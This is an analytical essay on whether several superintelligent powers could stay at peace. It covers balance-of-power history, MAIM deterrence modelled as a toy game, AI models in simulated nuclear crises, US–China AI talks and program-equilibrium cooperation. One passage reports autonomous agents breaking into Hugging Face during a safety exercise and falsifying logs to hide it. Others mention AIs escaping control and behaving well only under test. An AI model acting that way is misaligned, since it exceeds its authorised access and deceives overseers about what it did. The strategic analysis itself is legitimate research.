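*The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) tests whether geography can explain why some regions unify and others stay divided. Its simulation divides the world into small hexagons, each with its own terrain and farmland, and lets neighbouring states fight. Chance affects when wars break out and who wins them, so the simulated histories vary, but China tends to unify and Europe tends to stay divided.

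Mountains matter because of their location rather than their extent. More than 33 per cent of the traditionally agricultural part of China lies above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6 per cent of Europe. But Europe's mountains separate several regions of similar size, each able to support a strong state, while China has one great plain in the north. In the simulation by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, either the mountains or the location of good farmland is enough to produce the difference in political unity, which disappears only when they remove both.

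The result fits the conquest game, in which powers of similar size were more likely to keep the peace, although the European ones fought constantly. The simulation leaves out improvements in military technology, so we can learn little from it about what happens when an invention stops mountains from being a barrier. Unity is also not permanent in the simulation. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues open with the idea that an empire "long divided, must unite; long united, must divide", from the first lines of the novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*.

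Rome ruled much of Europe despite the continent's geography. ACOUP's *Collections* (2023), a series of history essays, describes how Rome's rivals formed two or perhaps three coalitions to contain it, as balance-of-power theory predicts, and Rome overcame them. In the Third Samnite War, from 298 to 290 BCE, it defeated the Samnites, Etruscans and Gauls together.

### Does balancing usually work?

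According to balance-of-power theory, states threatened by a rising power will strengthen themselves or form alliances until it can no longer dominate them. Scholars had drawn most of their evidence from modern Europe, where no power achieved lasting domination. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) therefore examined eight cases from other systems, covering more than 2,000 years. They include ancient Assyria, India and China, the Greek cities' response to Persia, the rise of Rome, and the states of the Americas and East Asia. Longer versions appear in *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007).

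Wohlforth and colleagues found no general tendency towards a balance of power. States often failed to unite against a rising power in time, or left others to oppose it. A coalition benefits every state under threat, including those that don't join, so each has a reason to wait. In one of the more extreme cases, Assyria dominated the Middle East for a long time while its victims fell one after another.

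*The Balance of Power in the Balance*, a review essay on this and related work, allows that a weak version of balance-of-power theory might survive. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, the reviewer's summary on Duck of Minerva, says the stronger versions cannot survive the evidence in the four volumes under review. In a weak version, states care about relative power and sometimes resist a stronger state. Few people would deny this, but it does not predict that several powers will remain.

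Eight cases are too few to estimate how likely hegemony is, but they are evidence against the view that rivals automatically stop a would-be ruler. They are equally evidence against the claim that history supports the inevitability view, because the dominant powers fell. Qin lasted 15 years after unifying China, and Assyria's enemies destroyed it at the end of the seventh century BCE.

The historical record shows that several independent powers can coexist for many centuries, usually with recurrent wars and long intervals of peace, but it cannot show that any such arrangement is permanent. None of these powers had weapons that made distance unimportant. Even between 1945 and 1987, 86 per cent of significant international wars were between neighbours, according to research that Jackson and Nei cite.

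### The peace since 1945

The strongest historical candidate for a stable multipolar state is the peace between the great powers since the Second World War. Korea, Vietnam and many poorer countries suffered terrible wars during that time, and Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea. But the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a full-scale war against each other, and the strongest powers have avoided one since the Korean armistice of 1953.

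This peace does well on several of the six conditions. The largest nuclear powers could expect to have enough weapons left after an attack to retaliate, so they had little to gain from striking first. No authority commands them, since the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto its decisions. Not every country had that independence. When Hungary tried to leave the Soviet bloc in 1956, the Soviet Union sent in tanks to stop it. There were therefore fewer independent units than countries. The peace also happened, so it does not have to be assumed.

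It has also survived large shocks. Several more countries acquired nuclear weapons, China's economy grew enormously, and leaders misjudged one another in the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet Union declined and broke up without starting a war to prevent it, although in Fearon's model a rapidly declining power is the most dangerous kind. All of these changes were slower than the growth some writers expect from superintelligence.

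One explanation for the peace after 1945 is collective security, under which all countries punish any aggressor. In *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook study when collective security or a balance of power can protect every state without anyone to enforce agreements. Jackson and Nei doubt that collective security explains the peace, because it works only if each country trusts the others to carry out the punishment, and many small wars since 1945 have brought no global response.

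History cannot yet show whether multipolarity can meet the condition that the peace must last. If the risk of a great-power war had been a constant 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for the 73 years from 1953 to 2026 would have been 48 per cent. At 4 per cent a year, it would have been 5 per cent. The record is therefore some evidence against a very high risk, but it cannot distinguish a permanent peace from one that will probably end within a century.

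The effects of trade and nuclear weapons also cannot be separated in the same period, because great powers have had both for most of it. The Cold War suggests that trade was not essential to peace, since the United States and the Soviet Union traded very little with each other and still did not fight. If so, the peace between them depended heavily on each side's ability to retaliate, which a new technology could take away.

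## Deterrence between states racing to superintelligence

Nuclear deterrence works only while each side can retaliate after an attack. A superintelligence might find a rival's hidden submarines or stop its missiles, so states have a reason to act before a rival builds one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that this gives the great powers a new way to deter one another, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI must expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

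The rivals have two reasons to interfere: the state could use a superintelligence it controls to dictate terms to everyone else, or it could lose control and put everyone in danger. The risk of losing control would make them want to stop the project even if they trusted the government behind it. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM can begin without a treaty, because governments only have to recognise the situation they are in. They also say they are describing this situation, not recommending attacks.

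### The steps of escalation

A state could begin by spying on a rival's AI project, then secretly interfere with the AI's training. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, software aimed at Iran's uranium-enrichment programme, as a precedent for secret sabotage. The state could next attack the project openly through computer networks, and then physically attack data centres, though they consider physical attacks probably unnecessary. The last step is to threaten or attack targets unrelated to AI.

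Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain these steps to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack on a training run for the start of a war. They recommend building large data centres far from cities and using inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. They also want the projects to stay vulnerable to attack. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences because those defences threatened the balance that kept either side from striking first. A similar understanding could stop states from fortifying their largest data centres.

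### When holding back is an equilibrium

Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM in words, but a small game makes its requirements easier to see. Suppose one state can either hold back or try to build a superintelligence that would make it dominant, and its rival can sabotage the attempt if it finds out in time. The values below are illustrative.

| Outcome | Value to the racing state | Value to its rival |
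|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 60 | 60 |
| The rival stops the attempt, and retaliation stays limited | 50 | 55 |
| The attempt succeeds | 100 | 20 |
| The racing state loses control of its AI, or a general war breaks out | 0 | 0 |

Let d be the chance that the rival detects the attempt in time, and s the chance that sabotage then works. The rival stops the attempt with probability q = ds. Let l be the chance that a completed superintelligence escapes control. If sabotage never leads to a general war, racing is worth

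50q + 100(1 − l)(1 − q)

and the state holds back if this is less than 60.

If the rival has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an attempt and a 75 per cent chance of then sabotaging it successfully, it stops 60 per cent of attempts. With a 10 per cent chance of losing control, racing is worth 30 + 36 = 66, so the state races. Racing is worth 63 if the chance of detection rises to 90 per cent, or 61.2 if the chance of successful sabotage does instead, so the state still races. If both chances are 90 per cent, racing is worth 57.6 and the state holds back. Sabotage has to be very reliable to deter racing on its own, because a successful attempt is worth so much.

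Fear of losing control also deters states from racing. Once l reaches 40 per cent, racing is no longer worthwhile in this example, even if nobody interferes. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a state would probably lose control if it let AIs design their successors at full speed, so a leader who agreed with them would need little further deterrence. MAIM matters more for leaders who trust their own engineers or expect to lose the race. A leader who expects a rival to dominate the world has only 20 to lose, and may accept a large risk of catastrophe to prevent that dominance.

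So far we have assumed that the rival always carries out its threat. Now suppose that any sabotage has a chance e of starting a general war. If the rival does nothing, its expected value is 0.9 × 20 = 18. With the original 75 per cent chance of success, sabotage is worth 45.75(1 − e), so the rival still prefers it if the risk of war is below about 61 per cent. But if the rival expects decent treatment under the leader and values that outcome at 40, it gives in once the risk exceeds 28 per cent. A racing state could therefore try to discourage sabotage by offering its rivals concessions, although they could not enforce its promises once it had won.

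A risk of war can also strengthen deterrence. At the original 80 and 75 per cent, a 12.5 per cent chance that sabotage leads to war is enough to make racing unattractive, because the racing state would suffer in the war too. So MAIM can work even when sabotage is unreliable, but then it depends on the same fear of uncontrolled escalation as nuclear deterrence.

Finally, a state has to know that it will be safe if it holds back. In the earlier case, where detection and sabotage each succeed 90 per cent of the time, a state that holds back does worse than the 57.6 it can expect from racing if its rival wrongly sabotages more than 24 per cent of harmless projects. Agreed red lines, such as a ban on letting AIs design their successors without supervision, would lower that error rate if the rival could observe violations.

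### Hidden projects and early attacks

Faster progress makes detection harder. If spies have a 20 per cent chance of discovering a project each month, they have a 93 per cent chance of discovering one that lasts a year. If AI research speeds up tenfold, the same project takes just over five weeks and the chance falls to 23 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves consider a tenfold acceleration possible.

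Governments may also respond slowly to what they discover. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* notes that the first foreign inspections of the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons programme took place two years after a defector revealed it. A delay of only a few months might be enough for an AI project.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a bid for superintelligence is hard to hide or protect. It needs a huge data centre, and most AI companies are easy to spy on. Burying the data centre would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could interfere during those years, or recruit someone inside. This is a good answer as long as the most advanced AI depends on huge numbers of chips in one place. If a project could run on many small sites, or needed less computing power because of better methods,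 spies would have much less to look for. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could help in that case by checking a site without revealing its secrets.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a scholarly critique of the idea that a country should race to build AGI first, treats MAIM as an alternative to racing, since mutual deterrence slows both sides. But if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only deterrent left would be missile attacks, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Companies have good reason to improve their security, if only to keep thieves out. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend enough security to stop well-financed terrorists but not the best-equipped governments. It is hard to see how an engineer could reliably build to that standard, because a flaw that lets in a foreign intelligence agency may let in others too, and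 a company that finds one will probably fix it.

Sabotage also gets harder as a project advances, which creates an incentive to attack early. Suppose a state could learn a suspicious project's true purpose by waiting a month, but waiting would reduce the chance of successful sabotage from 90 to 60 per cent. With the values in the table and no risk of war, waiting loses 11.1 if the project is a bid for dominance and gains 5 if it is harmless. The state should therefore attack at once if it thinks the chance of a bid is above 31 per cent. At that threshold, more than two-thirds of the projects attacked would be harmless. If every attack carried a 5 per cent risk of war, the threshold would rise to 42 per cent, so the state would still attack some projects that are probably harmless. The preventive-war condition described earlier puts the same pressure on a declining power.

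Such mistakes become more common when more states are involved. Under MAIM, any one rival can disable a project it considers too dangerous. If each of five rivals had an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one false alarm a year would be 23 per cent. During the Cold War, by contrast, each superpower mainly had to reassure one opponent.

Declaring the rules in advance should reduce these errors. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes a version of MAIM with many participating states, combined with close international cooperation. States would announce the thresholds at which they would intervene and how they would escalate, partly to influence opinion in other countries. This would help a government that wants to stay below the thresholds. But a less cautious government would also know exactly how far it could go, and a large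 advance just below the threshold might be enough to win.

### How large a lead is enough?

A leading state may not believe that it can safely slow down. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, above all China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer from anyone. Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones in evaluations, but Americans still describe China as catching up or about to win.

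Qian attributes this partly to weak evidence. Commentators mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, or treat resources as useful capabilities. In the game above, such errors make a state value holding back less, whatever its real position. Better tests of AI models would help only if decision-makers trusted the results.

If the United States widens its lead in order to feel safe enough to slow down, it can make China feel less safe slowing down. An American government might intend to use the lead to proceed cautiously, but China would have to judge whether a later government would use it for domination.

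### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

The game assumes that leaders weigh risks sensibly and understand one another's threats. If they rely on AI for advice, or let it act for them, the AI's behaviour matters too. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) studies this behaviour by having frontier AI models make decisions in simulated nuclear crises. The paper's full title attributes "sophisticated reasoning" to the models. Earlier work mostly reasoned about how such systems would behave, or surveyed people about their reactions to AI in nuclear command.

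Some of the earlier research that the paper reviews warns that AI could shorten the time for decisions and make it harder for each side to read the other's signals. The paper also cites recent experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, which suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. A government that doubted its own resolve could therefore strengthen its threat by automating retaliation. Under MAIM, this would help deter a real bid for dominance but also make retaliation triggered by a false alarm much harder to stop.

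Simulated crises are useful because researchers can repeat them and change one condition at a time, which they can't do with a real crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. For MAIM, the most informative experiment would let models choose between waiting and limited sabotage while varying how clearly they could see a rival's project. It could show whether the models attack too early or misread a limited attack as the start of a war.

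The results would still be weak evidence about real crises. A model may recognise the situation as a game, and its choices may depend on the wording of the instructions and the options offered. It has also learned from decades of writing about nuclear strategy, so it may repeat familiar arguments without any stable disposition to act on them. Small samples can also miss rare disasters. If a model launches no nuclear weapons in 20 independent runs, its true rate of launching could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A government would also probably give a military system different training, information and limits from those of a commercial model.

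### US–China talks in late 2026

After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China, the two countries that matter most to MAIM, announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They have not announced an agreement to limit AI development. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The American text uses the term "super intelligence" and the Chinese text uses "AI", but the difference is mostly one of vocabulary, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence in general.

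The incident channel could help with one of MAIM's weaknesses, which is that a state might mistake an accident for sabotage. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. If American agents accidentally did the same to a Chinese laboratory, China might think the attack was deliberate. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that unauthorised access by an autonomous agent would be a likely reason to notify the other side. Before the channel could be used this way, each government would have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for passing the reports on.

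In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries were setting up the channel and expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account was more general, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. It called for AI to remain under human control but named no limits on military systems. The same article also notes that Xi and Joe Biden agreed in 2024 to leave decisions about using nuclear weapons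 to people.

Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The rivalry over chips also continues. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres.

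Contacts between the two armed forces have also grown. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists talks on crisis communication in early November and on preventing unsafe encounters later that month. In early December, Trump and Xi were days away from their fourth meeting of the year. All this makes an accidental war less likely. But MAIM would also require the two sides to agree on which AI projects justify sabotage and how far retaliation may go, which are much harder subjects than reporting accidents.

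### A delay or a lasting peace?

MAIM is a way to keep the peace before superintelligence exists. Even if it worked perfectly, it would not show that several superintelligent powers could live at peace, so it is not yet a counterexample to the two-outcome view. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the standoff "is not meant to persist for decades". It could last that long only if the yearly chance of one state escaping deterrence were extremely small.

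*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* gives a reason to expect a less stable race. It models the strategies of superpowers and middle powers when no international agreement prevents dangerous AI development, and assumes that access to AI overwhelmingly determines the outcome. Once AI has automated most of the difficult parts of AI research, the best AI also improves fastest, so the leader's advantage can only grow. On these assumptions, a trailing state does better to intervene early. If it waits too long, it can only submit or hope that the leader's project fails.

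The model's conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that a lead grows. Under the growth law described earlier, a relative lead grows only while returns accelerate and physical limits are far off. The model is therefore most persuasive about a short period of very rapid progress, which is also when MAIM would be hardest to maintain. It sets aside international coordination, which leaves out several ways such a race might end peacefully.

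*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* treats MAIM as an intermediate state that might delay superintelligence by a few decades at most. Its author estimates the chances of each ending by first asking what the leading project will attempt:

| Attempt | Chance of the attempt | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Resulting chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant nation | 2/3 | 1/4 | 17% |
| Several powers | 1/3 | 3/4 | 25% |

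The remaining 58 per cent is the chance of existential catastrophe, mostly from AI taking over while nations compete or fail to coordinate. These estimates are personal judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. If the leading project were equally likely to make either attempt, the chance of a successful multipolar outcome would rise to 37.5 per cent.

The essay's multipolar outcomes need only last until the end of this century, and some would not be multipolar in Bostrom's terms. In one, the nuclear powers build a single superintelligence together, and it shapes the rest of history as they wish. With that much authority, it would be a singleton even though several governments built it. In another, MAIM keeps the leading nations at similar strength until they agree on a treaty that prevents any one of them from taking over most of the others. This is closer to a stable multipolar state,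 provided that whatever enforces the treaty does not become the highest authority.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope for a similar way out. As AI makes countries richer, they would have more to gain from cooperation, and could eventually develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision. One of the three, Wang, who is now Meta's chief AI officer, later wrote in a November 2026 essay that he found it "hard to imagine" that humanity could control a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field, VOA reports. Joint supervision would not remove the danger of losing control, but it could give engineers more time to work on it. The states would also have to choose between one shared machine and several separate ones. Separate machines could keep the powers independent, but each state would need a way to check that the others were not secretly building something stronger.

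## Agreements that AI systems can verify

A rising power in Fearon's model cannot prove that it will keep its promises once it is stronger. AI powers might be able to, by showing each other their source code, the instructions that determine what they do. Each could then check whether the other's code would make it keep its promises.

In the earlier example, a power's chance of winning a war is about to fall from 70 to 30 per cent. A war now is worth 60 per cent of the prize to that power and 20 per cent to its rising rival. If the rival could bind itself to take only 35 per cent for ever, both would do better than by fighting. Later the rival could expect 60 per cent from a war and would want to break the deal, but its code would prevent it from doing so.

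### Programs that read each other

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz gave this idea its standard form in 2004. In his model, two players each submit a program to play a game for them, and each program receives the other's source code before choosing a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

The usual test case is a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a version that the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld describes in the interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), each player either takes 1 for itself (defects) or gives the other player 3 (cooperates).

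| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get 3, other gets 3 | You get 0, other gets 4 |
| You defect | You get 4, other gets 0 | You get 1, other gets 1 |

Defecting always earns a player 1 more, whatever the other does, so without programs both defect and get 1.

Suppose both players submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." The two copies cooperate, and each player gets 3. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, because the other player's program defects. Neither player gains by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), four separate works describe this program, the earliest from 1984.

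Unlike tit for tat, this program responds before a betrayal, because it reads its opponent's intentions before either side moves. In principle, this solves the problem of Fearon's gunslingers.

Any difference in code breaks the equilibrium, even an extra space or a rewording of the rule as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate". Two powers that developed their AIs separately would therefore have to agree on the exact text in advance. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

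### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues therefore study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, which isn't obvious, since each must first find a proof about the other. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem, which concerns formal systems, where statements are derived from axioms by fixed rules. If such a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself.

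*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out the argument for a FairBot that faces its own copy:

1. Take the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. If this statement had a proof, FairBot would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true.
3. Step 2 follows directly from FairBot's code, so the formal system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate.

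FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, if its formal system proves only true statements. It also cooperates with FairBots written in other programming languages. The original version could search for a proof without limit, which no real machine can do. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that the result still holds if each program checks only proofs up to a maximum length, as long as that maximum is large enough.

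A more trusting program, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect, does worse. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, found that two copies of this program defect against each other, because the proof each looks for is also self-fulfilling. When the program meets a FairBot with the same limit on proof length, it cooperates and the FairBot defects. Two AIs that kept the peace unless they could prove that the other would attack might therefore attack each other.

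FairBot also cooperates with programs that would cooperate with anyone. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste, and propose PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies, but exploits programs that always cooperate. They defend this by pointing out that nobody feels obliged to repay a cold virus for staying mild. This is more worrying for weak powers, because PrudentBot cooperates only with those whose behaviour depends on how others would treat them.

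### Cooperation by simulation

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that proving anything about a large neural network may be impossible in practice. Running one is much easier. But if two programs simulate each other to see what the other will do, each simulation starts another, and the process never ends.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a simple solution. His program cooperates outright with a small fixed probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. If that probability is 1 per cent, a chain of simulations between two such programs ends after about 100 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and each program before it copies that move, so both players get 3. An unconditional defector gets only 1.03 on average, because Oesterheld's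 program cooperates with it one time in a hundred.

This works badly with three powers, because each program has two others to simulate. With the same 1 per cent chance of not simulating, every simulation starts 1.98 new ones on average, so there are more than 900 at the tenth level. It can also be unclear whom to punish, since a power that defects in a simulation may be retaliating against the third. Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many levels they simulate. They also prove that without shared random numbers, programs of this kind cannot reach every outcome that exact copies can.

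The methods differ in what the powers must know about each other:

| Method | What each power must know |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | The other's exact code, which both must have agreed on in advance |
| Proof | The other's code, in a form clear enough to prove things about |
| Simulation | The other's code and how to run it, but not how it works |

### Merging two powers into one

Two AI powers could instead build a joint successor, hand over everything they control and give it a weighted sum of their goals:

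U = wU_A + (1 − w)U_B

Here U_A and U_B measure how well an outcome serves each power, and w is the weight on A's goals. A natural choice for w is A's chance of winning a war. Suppose A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and a war would destroy 20 of the 100 units of resources, leaving 80 for the winner. A expects 48 units from fighting and B expects 32. If the successor uses 60 units for A's goals and 40 for B's, A gains 12 and B gains 8. The two powers share the 20 units that war would have destroyed, so both prefer the merger whenever war would destroy resources.

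The formula does not produce this split if each power values every unit equally. A unit spent on A's goals then adds 0.6 to the sum, while one spent on B's adds 0.4. The successor would spend all 100 units on A's goals, so B would refuse to merge. The powers could avoid this by writing the 60–40 split into the successor's goal or by drawing lots with those odds.

The problem is smaller if each power values extra resources less the more it already has. If the value each places on resources is the square root of the amount, the successor gives A about 69 units and B about 31. B still prefers this to war, because a 40 per cent chance of the 80 surviving units is worth only about as much to it as 13 units for certain.

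The powers also have to measure their goals on the same scale, because B could otherwise gain by multiplying all its stated values by ten. One solution is to score each side's total defeat as 0 and its total victory as 1.

Setting the weights by military odds also rewards arming before the merger. If A can raise its chance of winning from 60 to 70 per cent, its share of the deal rises from 60 units to 70, so it will spend up to ten units on arms. B has the same incentive. A merger can therefore prevent a war and still be preceded by an arms race, unless the powers merge early or base the weights on their strength at an earlier date.

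### Is the code shown the code that runs?

All of this assumes that the code a power shows is the code that controls its behaviour. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code one of the most artificial parts of their model. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that a rival may be unable to inspect all the code, and that the code's owner may change it afterwards. A power could also show a peaceful AI while a second, hidden AI controlled its weapons.

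Duclaux and colleagues prove that without this assumption, when each player can secretly replace its program with one that makes any move it likes, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect again. Testing a rival's AI does not solve the problem, because an AI can behave well in every situation that looks like a test and differently in a real crisis.

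Partial knowledge of an opponent can be enough for cooperation, though. In a computer experiment by Duclaux and colleagues, eight programs received imperfect information about which of the eight they were facing. Each cooperated only if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with if it knew the opponent's identity. When the programs required 80 per cent confidence, full cooperation became possible once the information removed 48 per cent of the uncertainty about that identity. At 50 per cent confidence, removing 14 per cent was enough, while programs that required certainty needed perfect information.

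We can learn little from these thresholds about superintelligences, which could write programs that nobody had listed. But real powers might well demand near-certainty. If peace with an honest rival is worth 50 to a power, a guarded stand-off 45 and betrayal 0, the power should lower its guard only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that the rival is honest.

If two powers build a joint successor, both can watch the construction from the beginning, so neither has to trust the other's existing code. But each could still hold back some of its forces, and the successor would have to be strong enough to defeat whatever was hidden.

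### Revealing strength without losing it

A power's secret strengths can also prevent a deal. Suppose that A and B are in dispute over 100 units and appear to be evenly matched, and that each would lose 10 units in a war, whoever won. A has secretly found a flaw in B's defences that raises its chance of winning to 80 per cent. B thinks the odds are even, so it expects 40 from a war and will concede at most 60. A expects 70, so it attacks. If A reveals the flaw to get a better offer, B repairs it and the odds are even again.

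The conditional disclosure that DiGiovanni and Clifton model could prevent this war. A's program would reveal the flaw only after B's program had bound B to give A a share that matches the odds A can prove, and to make no other use of what B learns. A would get 80 and B would get 20, each 10 more than they expect from fighting. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, agents who can make such commitments can reach efficient outcomes in equilibrium "without a third-party mediator". They also show how programs could carry out the disclosure, in equilibria where no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating.

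If A asks for such a deal, B may guess that A has a flaw and search for it before agreeing. The powers could avoid this by making disclosure routine and setting its terms before either has found a flaw.

Showing the code can be dangerous too, because a rival may find new flaws in it. A power could put its promises in a small separate program and reveal only that, but it would have to prove that this program controlled its weapons.

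### Too many possible agreements

Even perfect transparency doesn't determine which agreement the powers will reach. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, one player might always cooperate while the other cooperates only 60 per cent of the time, giving the first 1.8 on average and the second 3.4. The second player's program could enforce this by always defecting if the first refused the arrangement. The second could lower its rate of cooperation to one time in three, at which point the first would do no better than under mutual defection.

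Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because a program gains nothing by cooperating with one that always defects. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of their eight programs under full transparency, letting the more successful ones spread, and every population ended in full cooperation. This is encouraging, but the less successful programs died out over many encounters, and a world of a few great powers might not survive its first failure.

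The powers may also bind themselves to incompatible demands at the same time, as in the earlier example of two AGIs that each insist on 60 per cent. *Boomerang*, a proposal on an online forum, would require a delay before any commitment took effect. Each party could then confirm or withdraw its commitment, depending on what the others had decided. This would help powers that had all accepted the rule, but a power that ignored it and bound itself at once could still gain an advantage over those that waited.

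Barasz and colleagues admit that programs like FairBot turn such disputes into bargaining problems without solving them. They expect bargaining to be harder for three agents than for two, for example if the three must divide a prize by majority vote and get nothing if no majority agrees.

### Is a self-enforcing treaty a singleton?

If two powers merge and their successor controls everything within reach, the result is a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even though neither power conquered the other. The same is true if they keep separate governments but jointly build an enforcer strong enough to stop either from leaving the agreement. Both cases are therefore consistent with the two-outcome view.

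Two powers that cooperate conditionally, like a pair of FairBots, need no such authority. Each has its own goals and forces, and each decides for itself whether the other has met its conditions. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) gives a human example of separate promises that work like a joint one. Some American states have promised to award all their electoral votes to the presidential candidate who wins the national popular vote, on condition that enough other states make the same promise.

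A lasting peace of this kind would refute the two-outcome view, provided that each power could leave the agreement and still defend itself. FairBots make a better counterexample than exact copies because they can have different goals. If the powers' entire minds were identical, including their goals, a defender of the view could reasonably call them one agent in two places.

Bostrom's broad definition of a singleton, which can include a shared moral code, makes the boundary between a singleton and an agreement among separate powers less clear. A promise not to attack leaves the powers free to run their own affairs. But if their programs also divided up all territory, set the terms for newcomers and could never be changed, the powers would have placed a single set of rules above themselves. It would be fair to call those rules a singleton even if no central machine enforced them.

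Verification may push the powers towards a common authority, because they may need an inspector with access to everything to be sure that nobody is hiding an AI or a weapons factory. If the inspector only reports what it finds, the powers still choose how to respond, so it does not rule them. But an inspector that can seize whatever it finds, and is too strong for any of them to resist, is a singleton. If verification among superintelligences worked only with an inspector this powerful, agreements between them would support the two-outcome view.

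Merging also has an advantage over a treaty because the powers need to verify their joint successor only once, while it is being built, but must keep verifying a treaty for as long as it lasts. A treaty can be as permanent as a merger only if its inspectors improve faster than the methods of cheating, because with even a small constant risk of missing a fatal violation, they would eventually miss one.

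## Rival powers separated by interstellar distance

Powers need to verify each other's promises only if they can harm each other. Bostrom noted that many singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to ever make contact. According to modern cosmology, parts of the universe will one day be that far apart.

### Galaxies that will never meet

Space is expanding, and in the standard model of cosmology the expansion is speeding up. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) explains the consequences. Gravity holds some groups of galaxies together while the space between groups grows. The Milky Way and 54 other galaxies form one such group, the Local Group. Distances to everything outside it will eventually double every 12 billion years. In about 150 billion years, even light will be unable to cross to the nearest neighbouring group, so nothing that happens in one group will affect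 another.

Light that leaves the Earth today can never reach a galaxy now more than 16.5 billion light-years away, so we could affect less than 5 per cent of the galaxies we can see. Slower travellers have a much shorter range. *Seven Novel Observational Tests of General Relativity* (2022) calculates that a star thrown out of its galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light could cross only about 850 million light-years, measured by today's distances.

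In *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2022) calculated how many messages, counting each reply, a colony could exchange with the Milky Way before cosmic expansion cut them off. The limit is about 2,770 for NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, and about 70 for the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away. If settlers spread at nearly the speed of light, those in seven-eighths of the space they finally occupied would be too far away to send a single message home.

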